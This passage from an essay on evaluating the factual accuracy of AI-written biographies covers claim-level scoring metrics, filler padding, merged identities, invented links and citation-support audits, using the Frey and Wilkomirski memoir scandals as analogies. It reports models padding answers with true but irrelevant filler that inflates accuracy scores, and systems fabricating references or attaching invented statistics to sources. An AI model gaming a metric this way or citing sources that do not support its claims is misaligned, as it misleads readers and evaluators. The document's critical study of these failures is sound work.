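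Three annotators compared the two systems' lists of claims and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments, though the comparison left out SAFE's last step, which might have removed some of the trivia. As one would hope, VeriScore found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and almost none in short stories. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, running it with GPT-5, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version.

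### Turning results into a score

Let S be the number of supported claims, T the number of all claims, and K a target number of supported claims that a good answer should contain. The usual scores are:

P = S / T

R_K = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S is 0

P is **factual precision**, the share of a text's claims that a checker finds supported. R_K is recall, the share of the expected content that the text includes, and it stops rising once S reaches K. F1@K is the harmonic mean of P and R_K. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a text with almost no content scores low even if it is very accurate.

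Tarrow's biography has S = 6 and T = 10. If K is 20, then P = 6/10 = 0.6, R_K = 6/20 = 0.3, and F1@K = 0.36/0.9 = 0.4. The contradicted birth year and the medal that nobody could find lower the score by the same amount, because none of these formulas distinguishes them.

The score depends heavily on K. With K = 6, the same biography has perfect recall and scores 0.75. SAFE's developers based K on the answer lengths people prefer. *FactAlign* (2024), which follows their procedure, sets K at 100 and adds to every prompt a request for as many details and examples as possible. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compare, so adding a model whose answers contain more claims can change the other models' scores.

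R_K is also a poor measure of completeness because it depends only on the number of supported claims, not on which facts they cover, so any twenty give full recall. If records establish only eight facts about an obscure person, an honest biographer who states only those eight gets 0.4 for recall and can raise it only by adding something else.

Precision alone has the opposite weakness, because a model can score well by attempting only easy subjects. FActScore leaves out answers in which the model declines to write a biography. The small models in *It's All Training* (2026) achieved high precision partly in this way, since their training included questions for which the right response was to refuse, correct or hedge. Min and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing the refusal rate next to the score.

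### Padding that counts as accuracy

The model in the imaginary Tarrow example could double its F1@20 score by adding ten true statements about potatoes and the city of Leeds, even if it corrected none of its errors about her. S would then be 16 and T would be 20, so precision, recall and F1@20 would all be 0.8.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested five published training methods meant to make models more accurate. They first found that they could not fully reproduce any method's original results. They then applied each method to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the results with the original model. They used VeriScore on 495 requests for biographies and 253 other factual requests, along with two sets of short questions.

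None of the methods produced a substantial improvement. The comparison doesn't settle how well the methods work, because the researchers trained each one only once and with less computing than its inventors had used. Llama-3.1-8B is also a small model from 2024, well behind current ones. VeriScore found support for only about 12 of 28 claims in the biographies Llama wrote before further training. But the study also found faults in the scoring, and these don't depend on which model wrote the text.

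One of the models was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. Its answer opened with an apology that it might not have any information about him. The rest explained that garden designers take account of climate and soil, named three famous ones, and apologised again for having no information about Suarez. Nearly every claim was true, and the answer scored 0.93 on S / (1 + T), the training method's own measure of accuracy. A request for a biography of the humorist Shaolin produced an account of the Shaolin Temple, and the answer about Rangi Te Kanawa moved on to the career of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa.

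Amatya and colleagues call these supported but irrelevant statements filler. Every version of the model put filler in 36% to 46% of its biographies, except for one version whose method had reduced its answers to about a word. When the researchers stopped giving credit for claims that another model judged irrelevant, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the other requests. The untrained model's precision on biographies fell from 35% to 28%.

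The true effect is probably smaller. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones. So the filter threw out a fair number of claims that belonged in the biographies. The two also disagreed about roughly one claim in six, which suggests that relevance is partly a matter of opinion.

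FActScore's human annotators had dealt with this problem in 2023: they could label a claim irrelevant, and it then earned no credit. The automated version dropped that option and checked only whether each claim was true, which made it cheaper to run but easier to exploit. *Fragments* would have scored higher under the automated version, because an encyclopedia supports many general statements about Majdanek and Birkenau.

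### What counts as one claim

A share of claims is only meaningful if the claims can be counted. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Different lists can still give similar scores, and much of the variation should average out over hundreds of biographies, but it might not for a single biography. If one run treats "a botanist, born in Hull in 1908" as two claims and another treats it as three, the precision can change even though the text and the evidence are the same.

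Some of the lists included repeated claims or items that weren't claims. VeriScore treated bare song titles in an answer about the singer Mindy Smith as claims and marked them supported. The list for an answer about Jessie Mae Brown Beavers contained two copies of the claim that she was a community leader, the second with "an" instead of "a", and both counted. In the hand-checked sample, both researchers judged that 24 of the 300 supposed claims weren't claims.

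The target K added more uncertainty. The untrained model's biographies scored 0.44 with K = 5 and 0.33 with K = 29, a bigger difference than that between most of the training methods. Precision also depended on how answers with no claims were counted. The method that produced one-word answers had a precision of 10% on the non-biographical requests if such answers counted as zero, and 78% if they were left out.

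All this makes small differences between models hard to take seriously, and the same study found that changing the evidence source altered the scores more than changing the method did. It does not make the individual checks worthless. VeriScore's verdicts matched the two researchers' shared judgment on 84% of claims, while the researchers agreed with each other on only 78%. (The 84% covers only the claims on which they agreed, which were presumably easier.)

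### True claims in a false arrangement

Even a perfect list of claims and a perfect verifier would miss some falsehoods, because splitting a text discards the connections between its claims. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked a model about Dick Hanley, and it replied that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, but the Dick Hanley who died in 1970 was an American football coach. Wikipedia supports each claim separately, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100% even though it combines two people's lives.

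Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia, and gave models passages that could be about any of them. Their remedy, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, picks the Wikipedia page that best fits the group, and checks every claim in the group against that page alone. On 100 biographies by the model Llama-13b-chat, human annotators gave an average FActScore of 94.8% and a D-FActScore of 78.4%. Another model, Tulu, had a lower FActScore (91.9%) but a higher D-FActScore (83.2%). Llama had copied its sources more faithfully but was worse at distinguishing people with the same name.

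These models are old, and newer ones may confuse people less often, but the lawsuits by Battle and Keene suggest that the problem persists. D-FActScore in effect matches identities, which is much easier on Wikipedia, where editors have already sorted people onto separate pages. For someone without a page, a checker would have to work out which documents concern the same person, as The Smoking Gun did with Frey.

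The order in which a biography presents events can also mislead, even when each event, checked alone, is true. If Tarrow lost her post, then her marriage, and then began to drink, a biography that mentions the drinking first implies that it caused both losses.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from such rearrangements. They broke 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had a model write each new sequence as a smooth story. In one example, a man is violent, he and a woman break up, and she then goes out with someone else. Moving the outing to the start makes it look like the cause of the violence.

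They measured how often a checker scored the true version above a rearranged one, on a scale where guessing gets 50 and a perfect checker gets 100. FActScore, using the small model GPT-4o-mini, got 50.45. The same model got 64 when it read the whole text without splitting it. The researchers' own method, DoveScore, checks the events one by one and then counts how many pairs are in the wrong order. Tarrow's three events make three pairs, and moving the drinking to the front reverses two of them, so her score for order is 1 − 2/3, or one third. DoveScore still reached only 65 overall, and it did worse when the rearrangement was slight.

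The summaries are fiction. A biography with dates would be harder to rearrange in this way, because a misplaced date is a false claim that an ordinary check can catch. Rearrangement is harder to detect in undated passages, and Frey's memoir has many of them.

Claims could be written to include the connections between facts, but longer claims are harder to verify. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship solidified his reputation as a great martial artist. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation, but whether one solidified the other is a historical judgment that a verifier with ten search snippets usually can't assess. Such judgments are common in biography and history, and tend to be more interesting than the facts that are easy to check.

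### What an account leaves out

A text can also mislead by omission, which precision does not measure. Min and colleagues noticed this in a biography of Mary I of England. It accurately covered her father's annulled marriage, her exclusion from the succession and her humiliation at being declared illegitimate, but it never explained how she returned to the succession and became queen.

To detect a gap, a checker needs a list of what ought to be there. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build one from outside evidence, which for biographies means Wikipedia. They retrieve passages about the person, extract facts from them, and have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it answers the request) and again for salience (how central it is to the subject). They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and add them to get the fact's importance. The weighted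 recall is then:

weighted recall = total importance of the facts covered / total importance of all the facts

Suppose the list for Tarrow has four facts. The most important is that a court convicted her of selling another scientist's work as her own. It is rated 5 and 5, so its importance is 1 + 1 = 2. Another fact, rated 4 and 4, comes to 1.5, and two minor ones, each rated 3 and 2, come to 0.75 each. A biography that mentions everything except the conviction covers three of the four facts, so its ordinary recall is 75%. Its weighted recall is 3 / 5, or 60%. That is still generous for a biography that leaves out a fraud conviction, but the omission now lowers the score more than leaving out a minor fact would.

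Jafari and colleagues tried this on six models and the 183 people from FActScore. Before weighting, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the best result on biographies, with 14% precision and 11% recall. Both figures are low, but the models wrote roughly three claims for every fact on the reference list, so many true claims probably had no passage to support them. Comparing precision with recall is more informative than either number alone. All six models had lower recall than precision on biographies, though three of them showed the reverse on another set of factual requests. Models also covered the few most important facts better than the full list.

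The method improves on R_K because it checks which facts are present instead of how many. But its list of facts comes from Wikipedia, so it can't detect that a biography leaves out a criminal conviction if Wikipedia doesn't mention it. It would also have failed to detect the Swiss childhood missing from *Fragments*, because no public source described that childhood until Ganzfried and Maechler investigated.

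### The claims on which the story rested

When Frey called his memoir "85% true," he was giving its factual precision, the share of its claims that are true. Nobody has checked enough of the book to know whether the figure is right. If it is, it would be quite a respectable score for a biography, but nearly irrelevant to the complaint against him, which was that the arrest, the jail term and his part in a fatal accident were among the false claims.

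UPI's *Web site debunk's author's claims* (2006) quotes The Smoking Gun as saying it had disproved "many key sections" of the book. The site did not try to find out what share of the book was true.

If every claim had equal weight, even Frey's account of the Ohio arrest would score fairly well. A program would mark the arrest, the drinking and the kerb as supported, and the claims that he hit a policeman and had crack as false. The story about Holmen would also score higher because it gets his home town and his three sons right. In both cases the true details make the false ones more believable, so it is perverse to let them offset the false ones in the score.

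The Smoking Gun's choice was also efficient because much of the book depended on a few claims. Once the Granville police report had refuted the assault on a policeman, the expected prison sentence and the jail term in the sequel lost their basis too. FActScore's human annotators could account for such dependence in a limited way, by marking a claim irrelevant if it followed from an earlier unsupported one. A verifier that checks each claim separately may look for evidence of the assault, the sentence and the jail term as if they were unrelated.

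Weights could correct some of this. Jafari and colleagues mention 2025 work by Wanner and colleagues that also weights precision by importance, so that a false claim about a conviction would lower the score more than a false claim about a hobby. This would probably work for Frey, since any reader would rate the arrest as central. It would have worked less well for Wilkomirski. His official birth date, which pointed to the Swiss records, appears only in the book's afterword, so a model rating facts by their prominence would probably have given it little weight.

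## Checking the sources that a model names

FActScore and VeriScore retrieve their own evidence and don't use any sources that a model gives. But a reader who doubts a chatbot's sentence will naturally start by opening the link beside it. A link can fail in several ways, and opening it rules out only the most obvious failures.

### One sentence and its link

Suppose a model writes that Edith Tarrow, the invented botanist, was born in Hull in 1908, and links to an obituary on a local newspaper's website. A checker can ask four questions about that link:

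| Question | How a checker answers it | Possible result for Tarrow |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Request the page, and try a web archive if it does not load | The obituary loads |
| Is it about the subject? | Compare its names, dates and places with the biography | It describes a botanist from Hull who worked at Leeds |
| Does it say what the model attributes to it? | Find the passage | It gives 1908 |
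| Is what it says true? | Look for a record elsewhere | The birth register gives 1906 |

In this example the model has cited the obituary correctly, but the claim is still false. Conversely, if the obituary didn't mention Hull, the citation wouldn't support the birthplace, but Tarrow could well have been born there.

Errors have occurred at different points in the table. Riehl's case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. Keene says that Google cited an article that was about the right man but did not mention a life sentence. A biography written in 1997 could have cited *Fragments* for the claim that Binjamin Wilkomirski survived Majdanek. *Fragments* existed, was about him and described the camp, so only outside records could have exposed the error.

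Deciding whether the claim is true is also the only step that requires a source the model didn't supply, since the obituary came from the model itself. The other steps test whether the model reported its material accurately, much as The New Yorker's checkers did when they went through Neil Sheehan's filing cabinets. These steps are easier to automate, and the main audits of citations don't go beyond them.

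### Pages that never existed

A dead link in a model's answer may once have led to a real page, because web pages disappear. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are gone. They therefore looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they classed the link as stale. If it had none, they concluded that the page had probably never existed.

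They first tried this on ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, and the rest were models with ordinary web search. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links failed to load, and between 3% and 13% had probably never led to a real page. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rates of both and gave the most links, 113 per question. About a tenth of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent were dead, but the archive had copies of roughly two thirds of those, so they had probably led to real pages that later vanished.

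By contrast, the archive had no copy of any dead link from four OpenAI models with ordinary search, which suggests that these models made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results. Each model had only about 20 to 35 dead links, however, so a larger sample might have included some that were archived.

Rao and colleagues also collected 168,021 links from three models' answers to specialists' questions in 32 fields. Business had the lowest share of dead links (5.4%) and theology the highest (11.4%), with classical studies also near the top. These figures include stale links. For an obscure person's life, the share of dead links is probably closer to theology's than to business's, since the pages about such a life are likely to be few and specialised.

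The archive is incomplete, and a parish history site could have disappeared without being archived. Rao and colleagues describe their figures for invented links as lower bounds, but such gaps would make the figures too high, so it seems safer to treat them as estimates.

Dead links, at least, are easy to reduce. The researchers wrote a short program that tests a link and checks the archive, and let three models use it while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse because it kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. In the main test, the program could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site charged for access or blocked automated visitors, but most of these pages existed.

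A model that can test its own links should therefore rarely give dead ones. But the program doesn't read the pages, so a model that replaces a dead link with a live one may be citing a page that doesn't contain its claim.

### Invented books, reviews and court cases

Much of the evidence about the past is in print, and a reference to a book or article may have no link to test. The studies that Rao and colleagues summarise found that older models working without search invented references at very high rates. Walters and Wilder reported in 2023 that 55% of GPT-3.5's scholarly references were fabricated, against 18% of GPT-4's. A 2024 study by Mugaanyi and colleagues found that 89% of the DOIs (the codes that identify journal articles) given for the humanities were false, compared with 29% for the natural sciences. Those models are long obsolete, but the gap between fields suggests that historical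 references need particular care. A checker has to look for a reference without a link in a library catalogue or the journal's own index, because a model can invent a plausible author and title.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court penalised a New York lawyer for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Each such citation is a small piece of false history, since it implies that two parties went to court and a judge decided between them. Perplexity, an AI search company, produced invented reviews under the names of real doctors. These resemble the made-up quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's book, and a checker could deal with them in the same way, by asking the people named.

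### Working links that do not support the sentence

A page that exists may still not contain the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), who work at the accounting firm PwC, measured how often this happens in *Cited but Not Verified*. They had 14 models write reports in answer to 130 research questions. A program paired each sentence with its links and fetched the pages. A language model then judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it. These are six of the results:

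| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported by the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. Support rates were much lower, at 39% to 77% for the leading companies' models. The three open models often failed to produce a report with citations, and the weakest had a support rate of 24%.

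A reader who spot-checks a report by clicking a few links will therefore get a misleading impression. Almost every link from GPT-5.4 worked, and nearly all led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the sentence less than half the time. Newer models were not always better, since Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5.

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that a model could make. With a limit of two, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims. This fell to 46% with a limit of ten and to 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell less, from 80% to 58%. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout.

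The researchers think that the models have trouble keeping facts from many pages separate. This is plausible, and would resemble how models merge two people with the same name. But a model allowed only two searches may also write a shorter report with easier claims, and a small number of citations would make the starting percentages unreliable. GPT-5.4's 17% is also much lower than the 48% it scored in the main test. The decline is probably real, but I would not rely much on its exact size.

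### What counts as unsupported

Like factual precision, the support score doesn't separate contradicted claims from those not found. Both score zero, as does any claim the judge is uncertain about, so a support rate of 48% doesn't mean that 52% of the claims are false. Onweller and colleagues call this score factual accuracy, but it measures only how often the cited page supports the sentence.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), which tests reports about companies' shares, separates more of these results. It counts claims that a checker can verify, claims that the checker cannot verify, and claims that are missing from the pages cited for them. An audit of a biography needs the same separation. The paper calls the proportion of missing claims the hallucination rate, although a claim that is missing from its cited page can still be true.

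The PwC audit also depends on how its program pairs sentences with links. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every earlier sentence in the passage without its own link. If a model writes three sentences about Tarrow's childhood and cites a source only for the last, the program tests all three against that source, and the first two may fail even though the source wasn't cited for them. Longer reports may contain more such passages, which could explain part of the decline with more searching.

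The relevance test can reject relevant pages and accept irrelevant ones. The judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words, so a long county history that first mentions Tarrow in its ninth chapter could fail. The judge had to decide only whether the page and the sentence shared a topic, not whether they were about the same person, so an article about a different botanist called Edith Tarrow might pass.

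Finally, the judge was itself a language model. The researchers calibrated its factual verdicts by reviewing 50 to 100 of them by hand, which is few for an audit of 14 models. These problems make it hard to say how much of the gap between working links and supported claims consists of false statements, though the gap remains.

### Where the error enters

One way to find out is to trace a sentence back through the system that wrote it. Many deep research systems divide the work among agents, each a language model with its own task. A searcher finds pages and summarises them or copies out extracts, a researcher turns this material into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare the process to a game of telephone, because facts and citations can get lost as they pass from one agent to the next.

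Their method compares each agent's sentence with the material that the agent received. Suppose the orchestrator writes that Tarrow was born in Hull in 1908. If nothing in its material supports this, the orchestrator has hallucinated. If the only support is a note without a source, it has relied on uncited information. If the note did have a source, the orchestrator may have dropped the link, or kept only some of the necessary links. If the sentence passes these tests, the method moves back to the agent that wrote the note and repeats them, until it finds an error or reaches the original page.

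Hirsch and colleagues applied this to three open-source systems, using 20 research questions:

| System | Claims with adequate citations | Errors traced to the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% |

The result for AI-Q is surprising at first, because its orchestrator made mistakes in 31% of its sampled sentences and its researcher in 71%. But many of the researcher's sentences never reach the final report. The method also checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first error it finds, so when both agents mishandle the same fact, it attributes the error to the orchestrator.

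The kinds of error differed even more. In AI-Q's reports, about 31% of the errors were hallucinations, and most of the others were lost or incomplete citations for information the system had. In TrajectoryKit's, 95% were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that did not contain it. The difference may be due to model size, since TrajectoryKit uses a small model for every task, while AI-Q and MS-Agent use a stronger one for the orchestrator. Two systems with equally poor citations could therefore write very different amounts of false information.

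Human annotators checked the method on 50 sentences and agreed with 76% of its verdicts. Two simple repairs to AI-Q each raised the share of adequately cited claims from about 65% to 70% over 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. The standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the true gain could be quite different.

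This kind of tracing requires the system's log, which records the pages it retrieved and what each agent wrote. The log is a model's closest equivalent to the notes and tapes that The New Yorker requires from its writers. An outside checker who has only the finished report can tell that a page doesn't support a sentence, but not whether the model had better evidence that it didn't cite.

### Newer systems

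The companies have since released stronger models than those in the PwC audit. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) tested nine more recent research systems on 40 tasks. ChatGPT's deep research mode with GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100 for the quality of its sources and how well they supported its claims. Kimi K3 scored 77, Claude Opus 5 70, Gemini 3.7 Flash 46 and Qwen 3.8 Max 40.

These scores are grades against a list of criteria, so 86 doesn't mean that 86% of the citations were sound, and the scores can't be meaningfully compared with the earlier percentages. They do suggest that the choice of system still matters a great deal. That conclusion is tentative, because the automated judge agreed with people about which of two reports had better evidence in only 59% of 80 comparisons. It did better on the other four qualities the researchers measured.

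None of these audits gives a separate figure for biographies. Their questions are mostly about subjects like science, technology and finance, which have plenty of recent web pages. The same rates may not apply to a question about a grandparent's regiment.

### Who chose the source

Even if every link works and every page contains what the model attributes to it, the model chose those pages, so their agreement with its account is weaker evidence than agreement from a page that the checker found.

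Suppose ten documents mention Tarrow's year of birth, and each has an 80% chance of giving 1908 if she was born that year and a 10% chance if she wasn't. A checker who picks one document without knowing its contents and finds 1908 in it has good evidence for that year, because this result is eight times as likely if the year is correct.

Now suppose that the author has read all ten and shows the checker one that agrees. The chance that an author can find at least one such document among n is:

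1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance that any one document gives 1908. With ten documents, this comes to almost 100% if the claim is true and 65% if it is false. Producing a document that agrees is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true. (The calculation assumes that the documents make their mistakes independently, which real documents often don't.)

This can happen without dishonesty. A model that first writes 1908 and then searches for "Edith Tarrow born 1908" will probably find pages containing that year, if there are any. A verifier that uses the claim as its search query, as VeriScore does, risks the same bias. It would do better to search for Tarrow's birth without mentioning a year.

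Both memoirists tried to influence which evidence people relied on. Frey offered a professor who had supposedly been in the car, and Wilkomirski's afterword mentioned his birth document but dismissed it as makeshift. The Granville police report and the Biel register were stronger evidence because neither man had chosen them to support his story.

Frey also cited records he would not let the journalists see. In a promotional recording, he said he had gathered his medical, psychological, financial and criminal records from his time in treatment. According to *A Million Little Lies*, he refused to show them to The Smoking Gun and said he had also turned down The New York Times, though he had shown the clinic's records to Winfrey's staff. He said he had given them to "the people who were appropriate, who needed to see them."

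A source that an author names but withholds should count for very little, because a checker can't tell whether it supports the story. A checker has the same problem when a model links to a page behind a paywall, though the paywall is no reason to suspect concealment.

A source that an author cites is much more informative when it contradicts the author than when it agrees. If a model cites an obituary for the date 1908 and the obituary gives 1906, nobody can object that the checker went looking for a document that would contradict the model. Checking a model's links is therefore a good way to find errors quickly, but if the biography passes, the checker still needs to compare it with records the model did not choose.

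## What a missing record shows

A search for such records often finds nothing, and that result is hard to interpret because an invented event leaves no record and a real one may not either. The Smoking Gun treated missing court files as a reason to doubt Frey's arrests, while Wilkomirski's defenders argued that missing papers were to be expected for a child survivor. Both arguments can be sound, because the events had very different chances of leaving a record.

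### When silence is evidence

A missing trace counts against an event only to the extent that the event would have left a trace that the search would find. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to 1895, when the geologist Thomas Sheppard credited it to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued from absence, though he need not have been contradicting himself. Some of his colleagues thought that the sea had once covered the land and that floating ice had dropped foreign rocks there as it melted. Bell replied that a sea that high would have left traces all over the country, and geologists had found hardly any.

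Historians call this the argument from silence, and philosophers such as Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, have analysed it with probabilities. Let d be the probability that a search finds a record of an event, if the event happened. A search for a real event then comes back empty with probability 1 − d. If false claims leave no records at all, a search for an invented event always comes back empty. For k events, each with its own separate chance of leaving a findable record, the result is:

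posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − d)^k

The odds are the probability that the claims are true divided by the probability that they are false, so a claim with a 50% chance of being true has odds of 1.

Suppose a man says that police arrested him ten times, and a checker finds no record of any arrest. Suppose also that d, the chance of finding a record of a real arrest, is 0.5. If either all ten arrests happened or none did, the failed search lowers the odds that they happened by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A checker who began at 50% should now put the chance at about 0.1%. But if the man had three real arrests and invented the other seven, the search would still find nothing one time in eight. The missing records are therefore strong evidence that he was not arrested ten times, but much weaker evidence that he was never arrested.

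Suppose a biography makes a single obscure claim, that the botanist Edith Tarrow (an invented example) won a medal from the Royal Horticultural Society. Few web pages mention minor awards of her time, so d might be 0.3. After an empty search, a checker who began at 50% multiplies odds of 1 by 0.7, which gives a probability of 0.7/1.7, or 41%. The search has lowered the probability by only nine percentage points, and a verifier that called such claims false would be wrong about two times in five.

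The difficult part is estimating d. For a search to find a record of an event, somebody must have recorded the event, the record must have survived, the search must cover the place that holds it, and the searcher must recognise it. If each of these is 90% likely, d is only about 0.66.

### When every search has the same flaw

Multiplying the chances that each search misses a record is valid only if the searches fail for separate reasons. A checker who searched court and property registers for Raynor Winn instead of her legal name, Sally Walker, could find nothing in any of them. Similarly, if an archive is closed, searches for any of the files in it will all fail.

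Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a flaw in the search for the ten arrests. If all ten were real, the probability of finding nothing would be:

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1024) ≈ 0.101

The odds now fall to about a tenth instead of a thousandth, and a checker who began at 50% should still give the man's story a 9% chance. Another hundred searches under the same wrong name would not lower that chance much. The checker would learn more by searching for something that certainly exists, such as an arrest the man has documented. If that search also fails, the problem is probably the name or the archive.

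### Frey's untraced arrests

Frey claimed 14 arrests, but the formula does not apply with k = 14, because nine were juvenile cases that The Smoking Gun did not expect to trace. If d is close to zero for those nine, (1 − d)⁹ is close to 1, and finding no juvenile records shows almost nothing. Of the five adult arrests, the journalists traced only two, in Michigan and Ohio.

The North Carolina arrest is a better case for the argument from silence. In the book, Frey is wanted there for drug possession after skipping bail, which should have produced an arrest report, a court file and a warrant. According to *A Million Little Lies*, the arrest would have happened in late 1993, and the files of the county sheriff and both courts went back before the 1990s. One court handled felonies and the other lesser offences, so even a reduced charge should have appeared.

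The journalists and a local officer made eight checks, but all of them concerned the same arrest, so multiplying eight factors together would wrongly treat the checks as independent. Five also relied on Frey's recollection that the arrest happened in one of two neighbouring towns. The other three covered state records, which makes a wrong town a less likely explanation. The search in Michigan is also reassuring, because the journalists found a real arrest there despite a wrong middle name in the court record. But Frey's expunged case in Ohio shows that a court can have no record of a real arrest.

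When Frey reduced the North Carolina matter to a street confrontation, he agreed that it would have led to something like a citation. That claim has a much lower d, the chance that a search would find a record if the claim were true. If d is 0.9 for a drug arrest with skipped bail and 0.2 for a citation, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of the first claim from 50% to 9%, but the second only to 44%. The new version is harder to disprove because it would have left few records, but it doesn't support the version Frey published.

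The evidence against Frey's other claimed arrest in Michigan includes more than a missing record. Frey had said that he had not been back to the state in the 18 years since he left for university. If that is true, police could not have arrested him there for drugs during those years.

### Survivors without papers

The Nation's *Holocaust Denial*, a 1999 defence of Wilkomirski, pointed out that child survivors rarely have papers or living witnesses. It cited a survey suggesting that two in three had failed to win compensation because they could not prove what had happened to them. It compared the demand that Wilkomirski disprove his Swiss birth documents with the Swiss banks' demand that survivors produce death certificates for murdered relatives.

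This is a good reply to an argument from silence. A toddler in Majdanek had very little chance of leaving a record that anyone could find fifty years later, so d is close to zero. The missing papers also have shared causes, so ten missing documents are hardly more suspicious than one. The Nazis killed the people who could have vouched for such a child, and adoptive families often gave survivors new names.

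But Ganzfried's case rested on Swiss papers that existed, not on missing Polish ones, and a low d can't explain those away. The Nation argued that child survivors usually had false identity papers in their new countries, which might account for a misleading birth certificate. This explains less well the wartime records of Bruno Grosjean in Swiss foster care, unless Bruno was a different boy.

If he was, the argument from silence works against Wilkomirski, because the real Bruno should have left traces in the registries of a peaceful country, even if he later emigrated. Failing to find him there would be much stronger evidence than failing to find a Jewish toddler in the files of a death camp.

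The Nation also offered a witness, Julius Lowinger, who had lived in the Cracow orphanage at 15. Lowinger confirmed many details about the building and its surroundings, but Wilkomirski could have learned these later. Lowinger had not known Wilkomirski there, but this is only weak evidence against Wilkomirski, since an older boy might easily forget a small one.

### Scoring "not found" as false

FActScore and VeriScore do not account for d, because they credit a claim only when they find support for it. As Amatya and colleagues note, a true claim with no retrieved support therefore gets the same label as a false one, and the score depends heavily on which sources the verifier searches.

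They checked the same biographies against web search results and then against each subject's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and few that the web did not. Switching from the web to Wikipedia lowered the untrained model's precision from 35% to 14%, and moved two of the five training methods from scoring below the untrained model to above it.

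Part of the drop probably comes from the program's errors rather than from gaps in Wikipedia. The program searched each article for 25-word extracts that shared words with the claim, so it could miss a fact that the article worded differently. Two of the researchers read passages from the articles and, among the claims on which they agreed with each other, confirmed only 78% of the program's "unsupported" verdicts.

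Among the claims in the same hand-checked sample on which the two researchers agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of those it had accepted based on web evidence but only 65% of those it had rejected. The search results supported about a third of the rejected claims.

VeriScore accepted about 12 of the 28 claims (43%) in an average biography by the untrained model. If the error rates from the review applied, about 17 (62%) would have support. This rough estimate is only an illustration, because the researchers deliberately balanced the sample and the rates leave out the claims on which they disagreed. The other 11 claims are not necessarily false, since the researchers counted "cannot tell" as unsupported.

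### What the third result adds

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) distinguishes whether the evidence can settle a claim from whether the claim is true. A verifier that can answer "not found" preserves this distinction, which can completely change the assessment of a model.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles without using search. It began with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and followed the links in each article to new subjects. The researchers looked up each subject by name alone, so the model's claims could not influence which evidence they found. In a random sample of 1,000 articles, 567 subjects had a Wikipedia page. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims about them, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%. If the only labels had been "supported" and "unsupported", nearly a third of the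 claims would have counted as failures.

The results changed as the model moved away from Bush:

| Subjects | Supported | Contradicted | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link from Bush | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Three links | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Six links | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Absent from Wikipedia, checked on selected websites | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

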